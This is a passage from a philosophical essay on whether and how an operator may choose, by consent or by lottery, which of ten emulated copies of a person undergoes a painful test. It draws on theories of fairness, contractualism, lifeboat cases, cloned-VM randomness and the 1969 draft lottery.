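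### What a reviewer should require

A reviewer therefore needs a record of every refusal as well as the signed agreement. The record should list every time anyone loaded the snapshot, what that copy heard, what she answered and what happened to her afterwards. The operator shouldn't be the only person keeping it, because he can leave out the copies he deleted. A reviewer could compare the number of answers with the hardware's log of copies started. If some copies have no recorded answer, or the log has gaps, the reviewer should assume that the missing copies refused.

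An inspector could check the hardware without exposing everything Mara has ever thought. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind could do this job with full access to a private computer, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its code could be open so that everyone could check how it worked. Such an inspector could count the starts and look for unrecorded edits. It could also help in a case like Emma's, where a copy can't verify for herself that her adviser is independent or that another host holds her backup. The operator may control everything she sees, so somebody outside the machine has to confirm both.

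The operator should decide how to word the question and how many copies to ask before he asks any of them. If every copy refuses, he should cancel the test or change it substantially, for instance by adding a virtual painkiller. Starting fresh copies who don't remember the earlier refusals is not a substantial change. If most of a group of nearly identical copies refuse and one agrees, the reviewer should look for a lasting reason specific to that copy before accepting her agreement. Copies who have lived apart for years need less of this scrutiny, since one copy's refusal is much weaker evidence about the others.

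If all ten agree, as identical copies may, the reviewer needs to know what they agreed to. "I will go if you need me" may mean that a copy accepts the pain, or only that she accepts a one-in-ten chance of it. Once the operator knows which copy it will be, he should tell her and ask her again, with no other copy listening. The record should include her answer, even if she refuses.

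## Whether a lottery is fair, and whether it can replace consent

If none of the ten copies volunteers, or all of them do, the operator can draw lots. A lottery doesn't require the copies to differ in any way, and it treats them all the same until the draw, but afterwards only one of them is in pain. An equal chance may be worth little to the copy who loses, and it probably doesn't justify hurting her if she never agreed to take part.

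### What an equal chance gives each copy

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used lotteries to criticise judging a choice only by its outcome. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who would benefit from it equally. The outcome is equally good whichever patient gets it, so if only outcomes matter, tossing a coin is no better than giving the kidney to the first patient. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gave the second patient a fair chance. In Mara's case, nine copies finish at +8 and one at −42 whichever copy takes the test. Anyone who looks only at those figures has no reason to prefer a fair draw to letting an operator pick the fourth copy because he dislikes her.

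In "Fairness" (1990), the philosopher John Broome tried to explain what these figures leave out. He distinguished claims, which are duties owed to a particular person, from other reasons for giving somebody a good. He argued that fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. Two patients with equal claims to one kidney can't both have it, but each can have an equal chance of it. The chance is worth less than the kidney, but Broome called it "a sort of surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

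In *The Luck of the Draw*, Peter Stone defends lotteries without assuming that a chance is valuable in itself. He values drawing lots because it stops anyone's reasons, including bad ones, from influencing the result. But a lottery also excludes good reasons. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book's rule is to use a lottery when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones.

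This rule favours a draw among fresh copies of Mara. They have no relevant differences, so a lottery excludes hardly any good reasons for choosing one over another. It may not exclude many bad reasons on the first day either, although an operator might spare the copy he has just been chatting with. After a year apart, a copy may have complained about the operator or seen him break a rule, which would give him a motive to choose her. By then, one copy might also be much better able to stand the pain, and a simple draw would exclude that good reason for choosing her. In either case, a lottery only keeps bad reasons from affecting which copy suffers, and does not prevent an operator from running the test out of cruelty.

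Broome's and Stone's accounts can lead to different verdicts on the same draw. Wasserman's *Let them Eat Chances* (1996) discusses complaints about the American military draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970, in which officials apparently hadn't mixed the lots thoroughly. Nobody seems to have intended the flaw or known whom it would hurt. On Stone's account, the draws were acceptable because no official could have used the flaw to target anyone. But on Broome's account, some men may have had a genuine complaint because their chances weren't equal.

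Wasserman also raises the sceptic's basic objection that a chance of a meal feeds nobody. Someone who loses a draw for the last meal is as hungry as someone the cook passed over. Wasserman asks whether a chance, if it were a good in its own right, would become more valuable the longer somebody held it. The fourth copy finishes at −42 whether she lost a fair draw or the operator picked her without one, and she gains nothing from having had a 90% chance of escape an hour earlier.

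Henning develops this objection in *From Choice to Chance?*. In his example, several hungry people need one can of food. If the organisers first hand out can openers and then allocate the can, everyone should want an opener. But nobody should prefer that procedure to one where the winner gets the can and an opener together, and telling the losers that at least they each got an opener would be a mean joke. Henning thinks a chance may similarly be worth having within a lottery without being a reason to hold one. Suppose a rescuer can save only one of two people. He can toss a coin or save the person whose name he wrote down earlier, and neither of the two has any idea whose name it is. Henning argues that neither has a selfish reason to pay for the coin toss.

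Henning also imagines that you lose the toss and the authorities then consider holding a second lottery, in which your chance would be smaller. You would be foolish to protest that this deprived you of your earlier 50% chance. The fourth copy of Mara would likewise be delighted to hear that the operator might draw again, even if her new chance of escape was only one in ten. Henning accepts that lotteries can be useful and can make hard choices easier to live with, but he doubts that anyone has shown them to be a moral duty.

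Henning's argument seems right about how well off the loser is, but she may have a complaint about how the operator treated her. If he picked her, the fourth copy, on a whim, he put that whim above her interest in escaping, which was as great as anyone's. If he held a fair draw, he can truthfully tell her that her interest counted as much as the others' and that she could easily have been one of the nine spared. This explains why it was her and not the fifth copy, but not why he is hurting anybody.

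### From scarce goods to imposed harms

Most writing on fair lotteries is about scarce goods, such as kidneys, places on a course and seats in a lifeboat, and scarcity is an important part of the argument. If two patients need a kidney and only one is available, one of them will go without no matter what the hospital does. The best the hospital can offer both patients is a chance of getting it.

When a test is painful, each copy's main claim is not to be hurt. The operator can satisfy all ten claims completely by cancelling, so he doesn't need a surrogate. Broome's view of fairness supports this. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as holding that candidates with equal claims have been treated with perfect fairness if they all get the same amount of a good, even if that is none. Throwing the kidney away would therefore be fair, though we would object that it wastes a life. Cancelling Mara's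 test is also perfectly fair. It wastes 30 units of net benefit, which is a reason to run the test, but the draw can't give the operator permission to hurt someone for that benefit.

The experimenter might reply that the copies also have claims to the research. If so, the claims are unequal, because nine copies would each lose 8 units if he cancelled, while the tenth would lose 42 if he went ahead. On Broome's account, fairness requires claims to count in proportion to their strength. A draw among the ten would only determine which copy has the large claim that the experimenter then overrides.

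Some burdens count as scarce because somebody must bear them. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, argues that lotteries can fairly distribute burdens as well as benefits, and gives the Vietnam draft as the standard example. A conscript who had a real chance of staying at home has less to complain about than one who was certain to be drafted. But in the cases Steuwer discusses, nobody can avoid the harm without a moral catastrophe, whereas an experimenter can avoid it by forgoing some useful knowledge.

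### What necessity supplied in the lifeboats

American and English courts have considered whether people may choose a victim by lot in an emergency. In April 1841 an iceberg sank the *William Brown*, an American ship. Its longboat was leaking and badly overloaded, and on the second night the crew threw more than a dozen passengers overboard, but no sailors, to keep the boat afloat. Another ship picked up the survivors the next morning. Alexander Holmes was the only sailor to stand trial. In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), Justice Henry Baldwin told the jury that sailors have a duty to passengers and that any sailors not needed to work the boat should have gone first. Among people with no such duties to one another, he said, the fair way to choose is by lot, if there is time, and the others may use force on a loser who resists. The jury convicted Holmes of manslaughter, and he served six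 months in prison.

English judges were much less sympathetic to lotteries in *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884). After the yacht *Mignonette* sank, its crew of four drifted in an open boat with almost no food or water. The captain, Tom Dudley, suggested drawing lots to decide whom the others should eat. One man refused, and nobody asked Richard Parker, the seventeen-year-old cabin boy. They never held a draw. About three weeks after the wreck, Dudley killed Parker, who was already very ill, with the agreement of the mate, Edwin Stephens. A ship rescued the other three four days later. Lord Coleridge held that necessity was no defence to murder. He asked who could judge such a necessity and how anyone could compare the value of lives, and he pointed out that the men had picked the youngest and weakest. He also called choosing by lot, which he knew from the American case, a "somewhat strange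 ground". The court sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death, but the Crown reduced the punishment to six months in prison.

Nobody had drawn lots in either boat, so neither case shows that a fair draw would have led to an acquittal. Baldwin would probably have excused people who drew lots, but Coleridge probably wouldn't have. Even Baldwin's view depends on the emergency, because he supposed that everyone in the longboat, including whoever lost the draw, would have drowned if they had done nothing. The victim would have lost a few hours of life and a faint hope of rescue. The same was roughly true of Parker, who the jury thought would probably have died before the others.

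Mara's test involves no such emergency. If the operator cancels it, all ten copies carry on as they were, and the bearer is 42 units better off than if the test had gone ahead. The experimenter can't use Baldwin's reasoning to defend a compulsory lottery, because Baldwin's victim had very little to gain from the others' restraint.

Suppose the snapshot contains a fault that will destroy all ten copies within a week, and engineers can find the repair only by running the painful test on one of them. The bearer will survive the test and receive the repair. Without the test she would die with the others, so even as the bearer she is better off than if the operator did nothing. She can still complain that the burden fell on her, but that is her only remaining complaint, and a fair draw is a good answer to it.

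Emergencies like this should be rare, however, because an operator can pause a copy. Unlike castaways, who grow thirstier while they wait for a ship, the ten emulations would not get any worse while paused. The operator could save their states, switch them off and give the engineers unlimited time to look for a painless repair. An experimenter who claims necessity should therefore have to explain why pausing the copies would not work.

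### The argument from equal prospects

The best argument for a compulsory lottery applies even without an emergency. Before the draw, each copy's expected benefit is 8 − 5 = +3, compared with 0 if the operator cancels. The draw is better for every copy, so the operator can run it without acting against anyone's interests as they stand at that moment. When the fourth copy loses, he can tell her that he did what was best for her given everything anyone knew at the time.

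The general principle, called ex ante Pareto, requires us to choose an option if it offers every person better prospects than any alternative. Johann Frick defends this kind of reasoning in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). Contractualists, who follow Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Frick argues that when an act is risky, each person's objection should depend on her prospects before the act, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of death gives her only a weak objection.

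In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them, and factories can make only one of two vaccines. The first would save every child but paralyse one of each child's legs. The second would give each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, supposes that full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, which makes the first vaccine worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. A parent with one sick child would choose the second. Frick asks why the answer should change when a million parents face the same choice, even though some children would then almost certainly die, about a thousand on average.

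On the ex post view, which Scanlon held in *What We Owe to Each Other*, people object on the basis of how they actually fare. A child who dies has a stronger objection to the second vaccine than any child has to a paralysed leg, so doctors would have to leave a million children with a paralysed leg. Most people find this hard to accept. Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles which strictly rule out adding up harms would forbid all action if extended to ordinary risks, since even building bridges and driving to work will eventually kill somebody. A critic of compulsory lotteries therefore can't just say that the loser's objection always takes priority.

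The ex ante view also has awkward results. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, retells a case devised by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, in which a hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains one unexploded mine. You could remove the mine safely, but you would catch pneumonia. If you leave it, one labourer is certain to step on it and suffer ten times as much harm as the pneumonia would do you. Each labourer has only a 1% chance of being that person, so on the ex ante view each one's objection is a tenth as strong as yours, and you may leave the mine there. Moreau thinks this is wrong, because we know that somebody will be maimed, and not knowing who it will be is no reason to discount the injury.

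Scanlon worried about a rule even closer to Mara's case, under which the authorities would choose a few people at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. The rule might improve everyone's prospects, since almost everyone would get better medicine without being experimented on. If good prospects were enough to justify the rule, nobody could object to it. Scanlon took this as a reason to reject the ex ante view, although Suikkanen reports that Scanlon has since accepted it.

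John Harris proposed an even starker scheme in "The Survival Lottery" (1975). Everyone in his imaginary society has a number. When two patients will die without new organs, a computer draws a healthy person's number, and doctors kill that person and use the organs to save both patients. More people live to old age than do now, so an ordinary citizen should expect to live longer. Harris expected the objection that the healthy person is innocent. He answered that the two patients are innocent too, and could complain that society is letting two people die by refusing to kill one.

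Few readers have wanted to live in Harris's society, even though his lottery would save lives and give everyone better prospects. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the +3. The copies would get only 8 units each, and they have no equivalent of the patients' complaint, since nobody dies if the operator cancels. A common objection to Harris is that careful people would have to die for those who ruined their own organs. That objection would not apply to Mara, because ten fresh copies have been equally careful. But I suspect that most people who reject Harris's scheme do so because doctors would seize and kill somebody who had not agreed, and an operator would do something similar to an unwilling copy.

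### Justifying each stage to the person it falls on

Frick does not defend compulsory experiments either. He answers Scanlon's worry with what he calls a decomposition test. If a plan consists of several voluntary acts, each act must be justifiable to every person at the time of that act, even if the whole plan looked good to everyone at the start. Suikkanen reports that Frick thinks random conscription into experiments fails this test, because at one stage the experimenters hurt an unwilling subject and can't justify it to her at that time.

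The compulsory lottery fails at the same point. When the operator announces the draw, each copy's prospect is +3, and he can justify the announcement to all of them. Once he has drawn the fourth copy's number, her prospect is −42 if he starts the test and zero if he doesn't. The +3 no longer applies, and he has to justify starting the test to her when she knows it will hurt her. She again has the strongest objection in Scanlon's comparison.

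The vaccine passes Frick's test because all the doctors do is give each child an injection that is a good bet for that child. Some children still die of the virus, but no one harms a child who has already lost the gamble.

A wartime story that Steuwer takes from Anatol Rapoport suggests that people apply something like Frick's test even when much more is at stake. Pilots at an Allied air base in the South Pacific had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Half of them, chosen by lot, could have achieved the same results by flying one-way, with extra bombs and too little fuel to return. Those men would certainly have died, but the others would have stayed safe, so each pilot's chance of survival would have doubled to one in two. The pilots rejected the plan. Rapoport could not vouch for the story, but many people share the reaction. Steuwer's explanation is that, at take-off, the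 commanders could not have justified the plan to the men they were sending to certain death.

An operator might try to avoid the test by building a machine that draws a number and starts the pain in the same instant, so that he acts only once, while every copy's prospect is still +3. But he could still switch the machine off, just as he could stop hurting a copy that he had started in the middle of a test. If he removes the switch, he has deliberately made himself unable to respond to the copy in pain, and that doesn't seem to make his treatment of her more acceptable.

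Frick's test rules out some plans that offer everyone better prospects. All ten copies would choose a prospect of +3 over nothing, but the test rules out the plan unless the loser stays willing. Suikkanen leaves open whether Frick's answer to Scanlon succeeds. He proposes that people should be able to object both to how they actually fare and to the risks they have lived under. If Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith still has a complaint. On this view, the nine copies who aren't picked in a compulsory draw can complain too, because the operator exposed them to a one-in-ten risk of agony without asking.

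### What copying changes

If Mara takes a drug with a 10% chance of causing 50 units of pain, probably nobody gets hurt. But if an operator copies her ten times and holds a draw, somebody with her memories will certainly suffer, and the draw only determines which copy it will be.

The certainty that some copy will suffer matters less than it may seem. If all ten copies take the drug and each runs an independent 10% risk, there is a 35% chance that none suffers, but sometimes two or three do, and the average is still one. Frick argues that treating the victim's objection as stronger just because somebody else would have suffered in her place means adding up different people's complaints across different possible worlds. Steuwer makes a similar point with a coin toss that will harm one of two people. The coin could land on its edge and harm neither, but that tiny possibility shouldn't make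 an unacceptable toss acceptable. Likewise, adding a blank ticket to Mara's draw would not answer the bearer's objection.

Copying weakens the comparison with an ordinary gamble in another way, at least for Mara before the scan. If she takes the drug, only one of her possible futures will happen, and she can reasonably hope it is a good one, but if the operator copies her, all ten will happen. On Parfit's account, one of the people she has reason to care about as her own future will be in agony, so she can't reassure herself that she will probably avoid the pain. The +3 is then the average of what her successors get, and calling it her prospect obscures the fact that one of them suffers for the others' benefit. On a closest-continuer theory, she may not be in the draw at all. The draw looks much like an ordinary gamble only on Lewis's account, which holds that ten persons are already in the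 scanner.

A copy who is awake and waiting for the draw is in a more familiar position, because she has one future and a 10% chance that it will include the test. The argument from equal prospects therefore applies better to her than to Mara. But because she is awake, the operator can also ask her whether she accepts that argument.

With fresh copies, the operator has very little use for compulsion before the draw. Strangers differ in how much they fear the worst outcome, so a compulsory lottery would force timid people into a gamble that suits bold ones. Copies of Mara are all equally timid. If each of them counts a unit of loss twice as heavily as a unit of gain, the draw is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 84, or −1.2, and all ten will refuse to enter. If it is worth +3 to each of them by her own standards, all ten will agree. The operator would then need force only to hold the loser to the result,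 after she has lost her chance of the good outcome.

Copying also makes it easy to pass off a copy's ignorance as a fair chance. Suppose the operator decides to hurt the fourth copy, then starts all ten without telling them their numbers. Given what she knows, each copy has a one-in-ten chance of being the fourth, so she still calculates her prospect as +3. The operator has held no lottery, yet the argument from equal prospects seems to justify his choice.

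Rüger uses a similar case against Frick. A villain has put twenty-six hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. He can shoot at the one box with ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the twenty-five with heavy glass, whose occupants will survive but be permanently disfigured. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her, because death is so much worse than disfigurement. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in which box. If life is worth 10 to a healthy hostage and 9.5 to a disfigured one, each hostage's expected value is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view therefore implies that you should let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change what you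 ought to do.

Steuwer tries to keep the appeal of the ex ante view without accepting this. He distinguishes luckless victims, who had a real chance of escape, from doomed ones, whose fate was already settled although nobody knew it. The person in the weak box is doomed, so her objection counts in full. By contrast, if a roulette wheel is about to pick one of forty million Californians, each has only a tiny objection until it stops. On this view, the fourth copy has a stronger complaint if the operator chose her secretly than if she lost a real draw. Frick and Rüger deny that the distinction matters morally. Whoever is right, a figure of +3 that rests only on the copies' ignorance is poor evidence that the operator treated them fairly.

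### Three kinds of lottery

A compulsory lottery stops the operator from favouring anyone, and stops any copy from enjoying the benefits while leaving all the risk to her siblings. But a loser can still object that the operator has no right to hurt her. The lottery is easiest to defend when even the loser ends up better off than she would have been without it. This happens in the emergency with the faulty snapshot, and in the milder test, where the bearer suffers 4 units of pain but gets 8 of benefit and so finishes at +4. She could complain only that the others got more. Even then, an operator who can ask for her consent should do so, just as doctors don't force competent adults to accept treatment that would do them good.

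If Mara agrees to the lottery before the scan, the copies can't say that the operator invented the rule to suit himself. She couldn't have known which copy would lose, so she couldn't favour any of them, and each copy remembers approving of the lottery. This is a good way to choose the method, but it doesn't give the operator authority to enforce the result, because a competent copy can withdraw an agreement that Mara made before the copy existed.

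A lottery among willing copies comes closest to answering the loser's whole complaint. The operator can tell her that he chose her over the other willing copies because she lost the draw, and that he may hurt her because she herself currently consents. The lottery passes Frick's test as long as she still agrees when the experiment begins, because he can then justify that stage to her too.

Getting enough copies to join is difficult. With *k* copies in the draw, each has an expected gain of 8 − 50/*k* units, which is +3 if all ten take part and about +0.9 with seven, but just below zero with six. A copy who stays out gets the full 8 units if the others go ahead. New copies will probably all make the same choice, but once they have diverged, a selfish copy will stay out and hope that the others are more generous.

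If the draw would happen anyway, caring about the others gives her enough reason to join only if she cares about each of them at least as much as about herself. With *k* copies already in the draw, her joining lowers the burden that each of them expects from 50/*k* to 50/(*k* + 1). These reductions add up to 50/(*k* + 1), which is exactly the burden she expects to take on. Even if she cares less about the others than about herself, she might join because she thinks it unfair to take the benefit without sharing the risk.

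The operator can make joining more attractive by promising to hold the draw only if all ten copies enter. Nobody can then leave the risk to her siblings, and each copy has to choose between +3 and nothing. But the rule also gives every copy a veto, and the other nine will know if somebody uses it. If they can find out who, they may pressure her until she gives in, which would make the lottery effectively compulsory.

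## How to run a draw among copies

Once enough copies have agreed to enter a lottery, somebody has to hold it, and bad timing or a faulty random-number generator can spoil even a fair rule. The organiser should work in this order:

1. Close the list of candidates, which should name every copy that currently consents to take part.
2. Set each candidate's odds.
3. Publish the rule, including the source of randomness, the time of the draw, what happens after a tie, and which faults would void the result.
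4. Hold the draw once.
5. Ask an outsider to verify it.
6. Hear objections before the test begins.

The list, the odds and the rule come first because anyone who already knew the result could adjust them to change it.

### Whether ignorance is enough

An operator might try to skip the draw by announcing, before he copies Mara, that copy 7 will take the test. Each copy who doesn't know her number then puts her chance of taking the test at one in ten, as she would if he had picked a copy in secret.

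Elga argues in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* that a copy who cannot tell which one she is should consider each possibility equally likely. In his example, researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al, and both men wake in states that neither could tell apart. The researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and does not affect the duplication. A man who wakes should give heads a probability of 10%, even if he then learns that he is Al.

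Suppose he learns instead that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga compares this with a case where the researchers let only one man wake, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Someone with these memories would wake either way, so the man who wakes learns nothing about the coin from waking, and the probability of heads is again 10%.

Heads-and-Al must be one ninth as likely as either tails-and-Al or tails-and-duplicate, so the two tails cases are equally likely. Together they have a probability of 90%, so each is 45%. Heads-and-Al is then 5%, which leaves 5% for heads-and-duplicate. The man should therefore think it equally likely that he is Al or the duplicate. The same reasoning works for any two of Mara's copies as long as they can't see or remember anything that distinguishes them, so a copy who finds a 7 painted on her door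 should abandon the one-in-ten figure.

But the figure only measures what each copy doesn't know. No chance event selected copy 7. In "Just Lotteries" (1988), Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager agree with the social theorist Jon Elster that one random event anywhere in the chain makes a lottery's outcome random, even if it comes early. They call this the principle of convolution. On their view, the operator could roll a ten-sided die before copying Mara and name the copy with that number. If he chose 7 because he likes the number, the chain contains no random event and the principle doesn't apply.

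Wasserman thinks it can be enough that nobody knows the outcome. He suggests settling a choice by whether a newly discovered star cluster contains an odd or even number of stars, which is already fixed but unknown. Broome disagrees, because he thinks a candidate has a complaint if her winning was "never on the cards". After the operator's announcement, copy 7 had no prospect of escaping.

The operator can rebut a charge of favouritism more easily than he could with ordinary people. When he said "seven", none of the copies existed and all were going to be alike, so he can't have been favouring anyone. But once they are running, he may be the only person who knows which copy is which, and he could secretly renumber them. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, argues that suspicion of bias in a "natural" lottery can be a reason to construct an artificial one. A die costs almost nothing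 and should satisfy both Wasserman and Broome. The operator should roll it after the copying, because he can't know which copies are willing until he asks them.

### Who is on the list

Each entry on the list should identify one running copy, for example by her machine and starting time, and the organiser should publish the list before the draw. *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) reports that American draft officials took this precaution in 1917, announcing men's serial numbers several days early so that nobody could suspect them of handing out favourable numbers afterwards. Draft officials also had to count carefully. In 1940 they prepared 9,000 numbered capsules but drew only 8,994, and had to hold a "little lottery" for the missing six, which went to the end of the order.

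The list for a draw among copies is unusually easy to manipulate because an operator can add or delete copies. If he adds ten new copies to Mara's ten, the risk to each of the first ten falls from 10% to 5%, and there is an even chance that a newcomer will take the test. The existing copies may all welcome this, much as they would welcome an eleventh copy made to take the test in their place. If he instead deletes five of the ten, he doubles the risk to the rest. An operator who wants the fourth copy to lose can therefore raise her risk by finding technical reasons to delete the others.

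A candidate can also be copied against her interests. Suppose the operator turns the third copy into five just before the draw, making fourteen candidates. The risk to each of the other nine falls from 10% to about 7%, but the chance that one of the third copy's five successors serves is 36%. If she cares about each successor as her own future, as Parfit's account allows, she has good reason to object. The successors should instead share her one ticket and draw again among themselves if it is drawn. Each of them then has a 2% risk, and everyone else still has a 10% risk.

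In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), a paper on cloning the virtual machines behind Amazon's cloud services, notes that copying a machine without changing its identity could count as an unintentional Sybil attack. The copies of Mara are real individuals, so the organiser has no false entries to throw out. He needs a closing time for the list instead. If any copy is started or deleted after that time, he must reopen the list and ask everyone to consent again.

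Adding copies is even more deceptive if the operator has already named copy 7. Suppose he starts another 990 and tells none of the copies their numbers. Each should now think she has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the seventh, although the seventh is no safer than before. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with this feature of his argument. In his example, Dr. Evil is threatened with the torture of a duplicate who might be himself. Dr. Evil could protect himself by creating hundreds more duplicates under a different threat, and his enemies could respond by creating thousands. In a real draw, extra candidates at least reduce each copy's risk.

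### Repeated tests and unequal odds

Fresh copies have equal claims to be spared, so they should have equal odds in a single draw. Over several tests, equal odds in each draw can still spread the burden very unequally. If researchers run ten tests on ten copies and draw one copy independently for each test, a given copy has a 35% chance of never being chosen and a 26% chance of being chosen at least twice. The organiser can avoid this by removing each chosen copy from the pool, so that every copy is chosen exactly once.

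| Times a copy serves | Her result after ten tests | Chance with independent draws | Chance without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | +80 | 35% | 0% |
| Once | +30 | 39% | 100% |
| Twice | −20 | 19% | 0% |
| Three times or more | −70 or worse | 7% | 0% |

Drawing without replacement gives copies who have not yet served a reason to withdraw consent partway through, though it otherwise looks clearly better because the average is +30 either way. After four tests, the four copies who have served are each at −18 and the other six are at +32. If the programme continues, each of those six will gain 48 more units and lose 50. A selfish copy would withdraw at this point, and she has the right to. Anyone drawn early is therefore relying on the others to stay in after they have already benefited, and the organiser should tell each copy this before she agrees.

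As a compromise, the organiser could weight the odds by giving two tickets to each copy who hasn't served and one to each copy who has. The second draw would then have nineteen tickets, so the copy who had already served would have a 5.3% chance of serving again, and each of the others a 10.5% chance. A copy who had not yet served would expect to gain from each further test until eight of her siblings had served. Under strict turn-taking, she would expect to gain only until four had served.

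The organiser must keep a record, outside the copies' memories, of who has served. If he erases a test from the bearer's memory, she'll enter the next draw believing she has never had a turn and won't know she has grounds to complain.

Copies who have diverged may also differ in how much the test would hurt them. Suppose one of ten copies would suffer 100 units of pain and the others 50 each. With equal odds, the expected total is 55 units. If she has one ticket and the others have two each, every copy's expected pain is the same, about 5.3 units, and the expected total falls to 52.6. Leaving her out reduces the total to 50 but raises each other copy's risk of being chosen to 11.1%.

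If one copy would suffer twice as much as the others, the draw could give her a smaller chance of being picked or leave her out. Broome's theory supports a smaller chance, since he thinks chances can reflect the strength of people's claims. Stone treats a lottery as a way to choose between equal claims, which favours leaving her out. I would leave her out if the difference is large and well established, because that spares her the greater suffering and adds only a small risk for each of the others. But every copy has a motive to exaggerate her own sensitivity, so the evidence should come from somebody outside the group.

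### Why copies need outside randomness

If each copy rolls a die in her virtual room, and the software that moves the die was part of the snapshot, all ten dice may well land on the same face. Computers usually get "random" numbers from a generator, a program that turns a starting value, called a seed, into a long sequence with no obvious pattern. Copying a snapshot also copies the generator's state, and two generators in the same state produce the same sequence.

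This happens to ordinary virtual machines, which are whole computers running as software. In *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG*, Everspaugh, Zhai and colleagues tested Linux's random number generator without a hardware source of randomness. They found cases where it produced exactly the same bits every time a machine resumed from the same snapshot. Many newer processors have a hardware source that makes the clones' numbers differ. *Entropy for Clones*, a guide for the virtual machine software Firecracker, notes that they may still not differ enough for security. It describes the conservative approach as clearing and reseeding the generator before a clone does anything else.

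Reseeding the operating system's random number generator is not always enough. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* explains that many programs have their own generators, which continue from their copied state. For Mara's copies, such a program could be the one that runs the virtual room or the one that supplies noise to her simulated neurons. Asking each copy to think of a number is no better, because fresh copies will tend to think of the same one.

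The copies' random numbers have to be unpredictable as well as different. Making each clone skip ahead in its sequence doesn't guarantee different numbers because, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Random numbers and virtual-machine forks* (2022), several clones of one original would all skip to the same place. Mixing each copy's serial number into the seed would make their numbers differ, but anyone with the snapshot could then calculate the result in advance. They could also start the copies privately, watch the result, and rearrange the list before the official draw.

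Computer scientists have studied a more general form of this problem, called leader election, in which a group of connected processors has to choose exactly one of its members. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical processors in a ring cannot be sure of doing this by following a fixed program. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, describe her argument for a ring of four. Processors on opposite sides of the ring are always in the same state, so if one becomes the leader, the one opposite does too. Either the group ends up with two leaders or the program never finishes. Ten fresh copies trying to reason their way to a single bearer face the same obstacle, which is also why they all answer a call for volunteers alike.

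Itai and Rodeh give each processor an independent random-number generator, which determines at random whether it becomes a candidate, much as Mara's copies could roll dice to find a volunteer. In their method, though, when there are several candidates, only those go on to the next round. This takes fewer than *e* (about 2.7) rounds on average, however large the group. They also mention that processors with unique identity numbers can pick the one with the highest number. Mara's copies could do the same with their serial numbers, but that would be designating a copy rather than drawing one at random. Leader election only has to produce one leader, while a fair draw also has to give every candidate the right chance of being chosen.

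### Drawing the numbers

The organiser can break the symmetry with a physical device, such as one that measures electronic noise or a quantum process. The device must sit outside the emulations, and the organiser should discard anything it produced before the list closed. Each copy then requests a 20-bit number (a whole number from 0 to 1,048,575) from the device, and the organiser selects the copy with the lowest. If two copies tie for lowest, they draw again.

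Ten copies form 45 pairs, so the chance of any tie is about 45 in 1,048,576, or 4 in 100,000. Only a tie for the lowest number affects the result, and the chance of that is about 5 in a million. Ties are so rare that even a harmless one is a reason to stop and inspect the device. If all ten numbers match, the organiser has almost certainly copied the generator. To weight the odds, the organiser can give a copy two tickets, so that she draws two numbers and her lower one counts.

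No copy should be able to change her number after seeing someone else's. To prevent this, the device can publish a cryptographic hash of each number, a code that is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and reveal the numbers together later. It should add a long random string to each number before calculating the hash. Otherwise anyone could hash all the million or so possible numbers and find the match.

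Revealing the numbers together also spares the copies from watching their odds change. In Graham Greene's *The Tenth Man*, thirty hostages draw slips of paper from a shoe, in alphabetical order, to choose which three of them will be executed. Each man has a 10% chance wherever he comes in the alphabet, but the later ones have to watch their odds change as the others draw. Letsou, Naeh and Segal use the story to introduce a model in which people prefer some fair procedures to others. The organiser could ask Mara's copies whether they would prefer to see the numbers together or one at a time, and fresh copies will probably agree with each other.

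Even with a perfect device, an operator could cheat by drawing more than once. He could save all ten copies just before the draw, look at the result, and restore them if he didn't like it. None of the copies would remember the earlier draw. If he wanted the fourth copy to lose, he would need ten attempts on average. An outside witness should therefore record every request to the device, on hardware the operator can't restore. The organiser could also add a number that nobody can redraw, such as the result of a named public lottery on a date announced in advance.

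### What went wrong in the 1969 draft lottery

On 1 December 1969, American officials held a televised lottery to decide the order in which they would call up men for the Vietnam War. They drew capsules containing the 366 possible birthdays from a glass bowl, and the men whose birthdays were drawn first would be called up first.

Fienberg describes how two officials prepared the capsules. They put January's into a wooden box, added February's, and pushed the two months together with a cardboard divider. They repeated this with each later month, so January's capsules were mixed eleven times and December's only once. One of the officials shook the box several times and carried it up three flights of stairs. Somebody later carried it back down and poured the capsules into the bowl. Nobody then stirred them, and the people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

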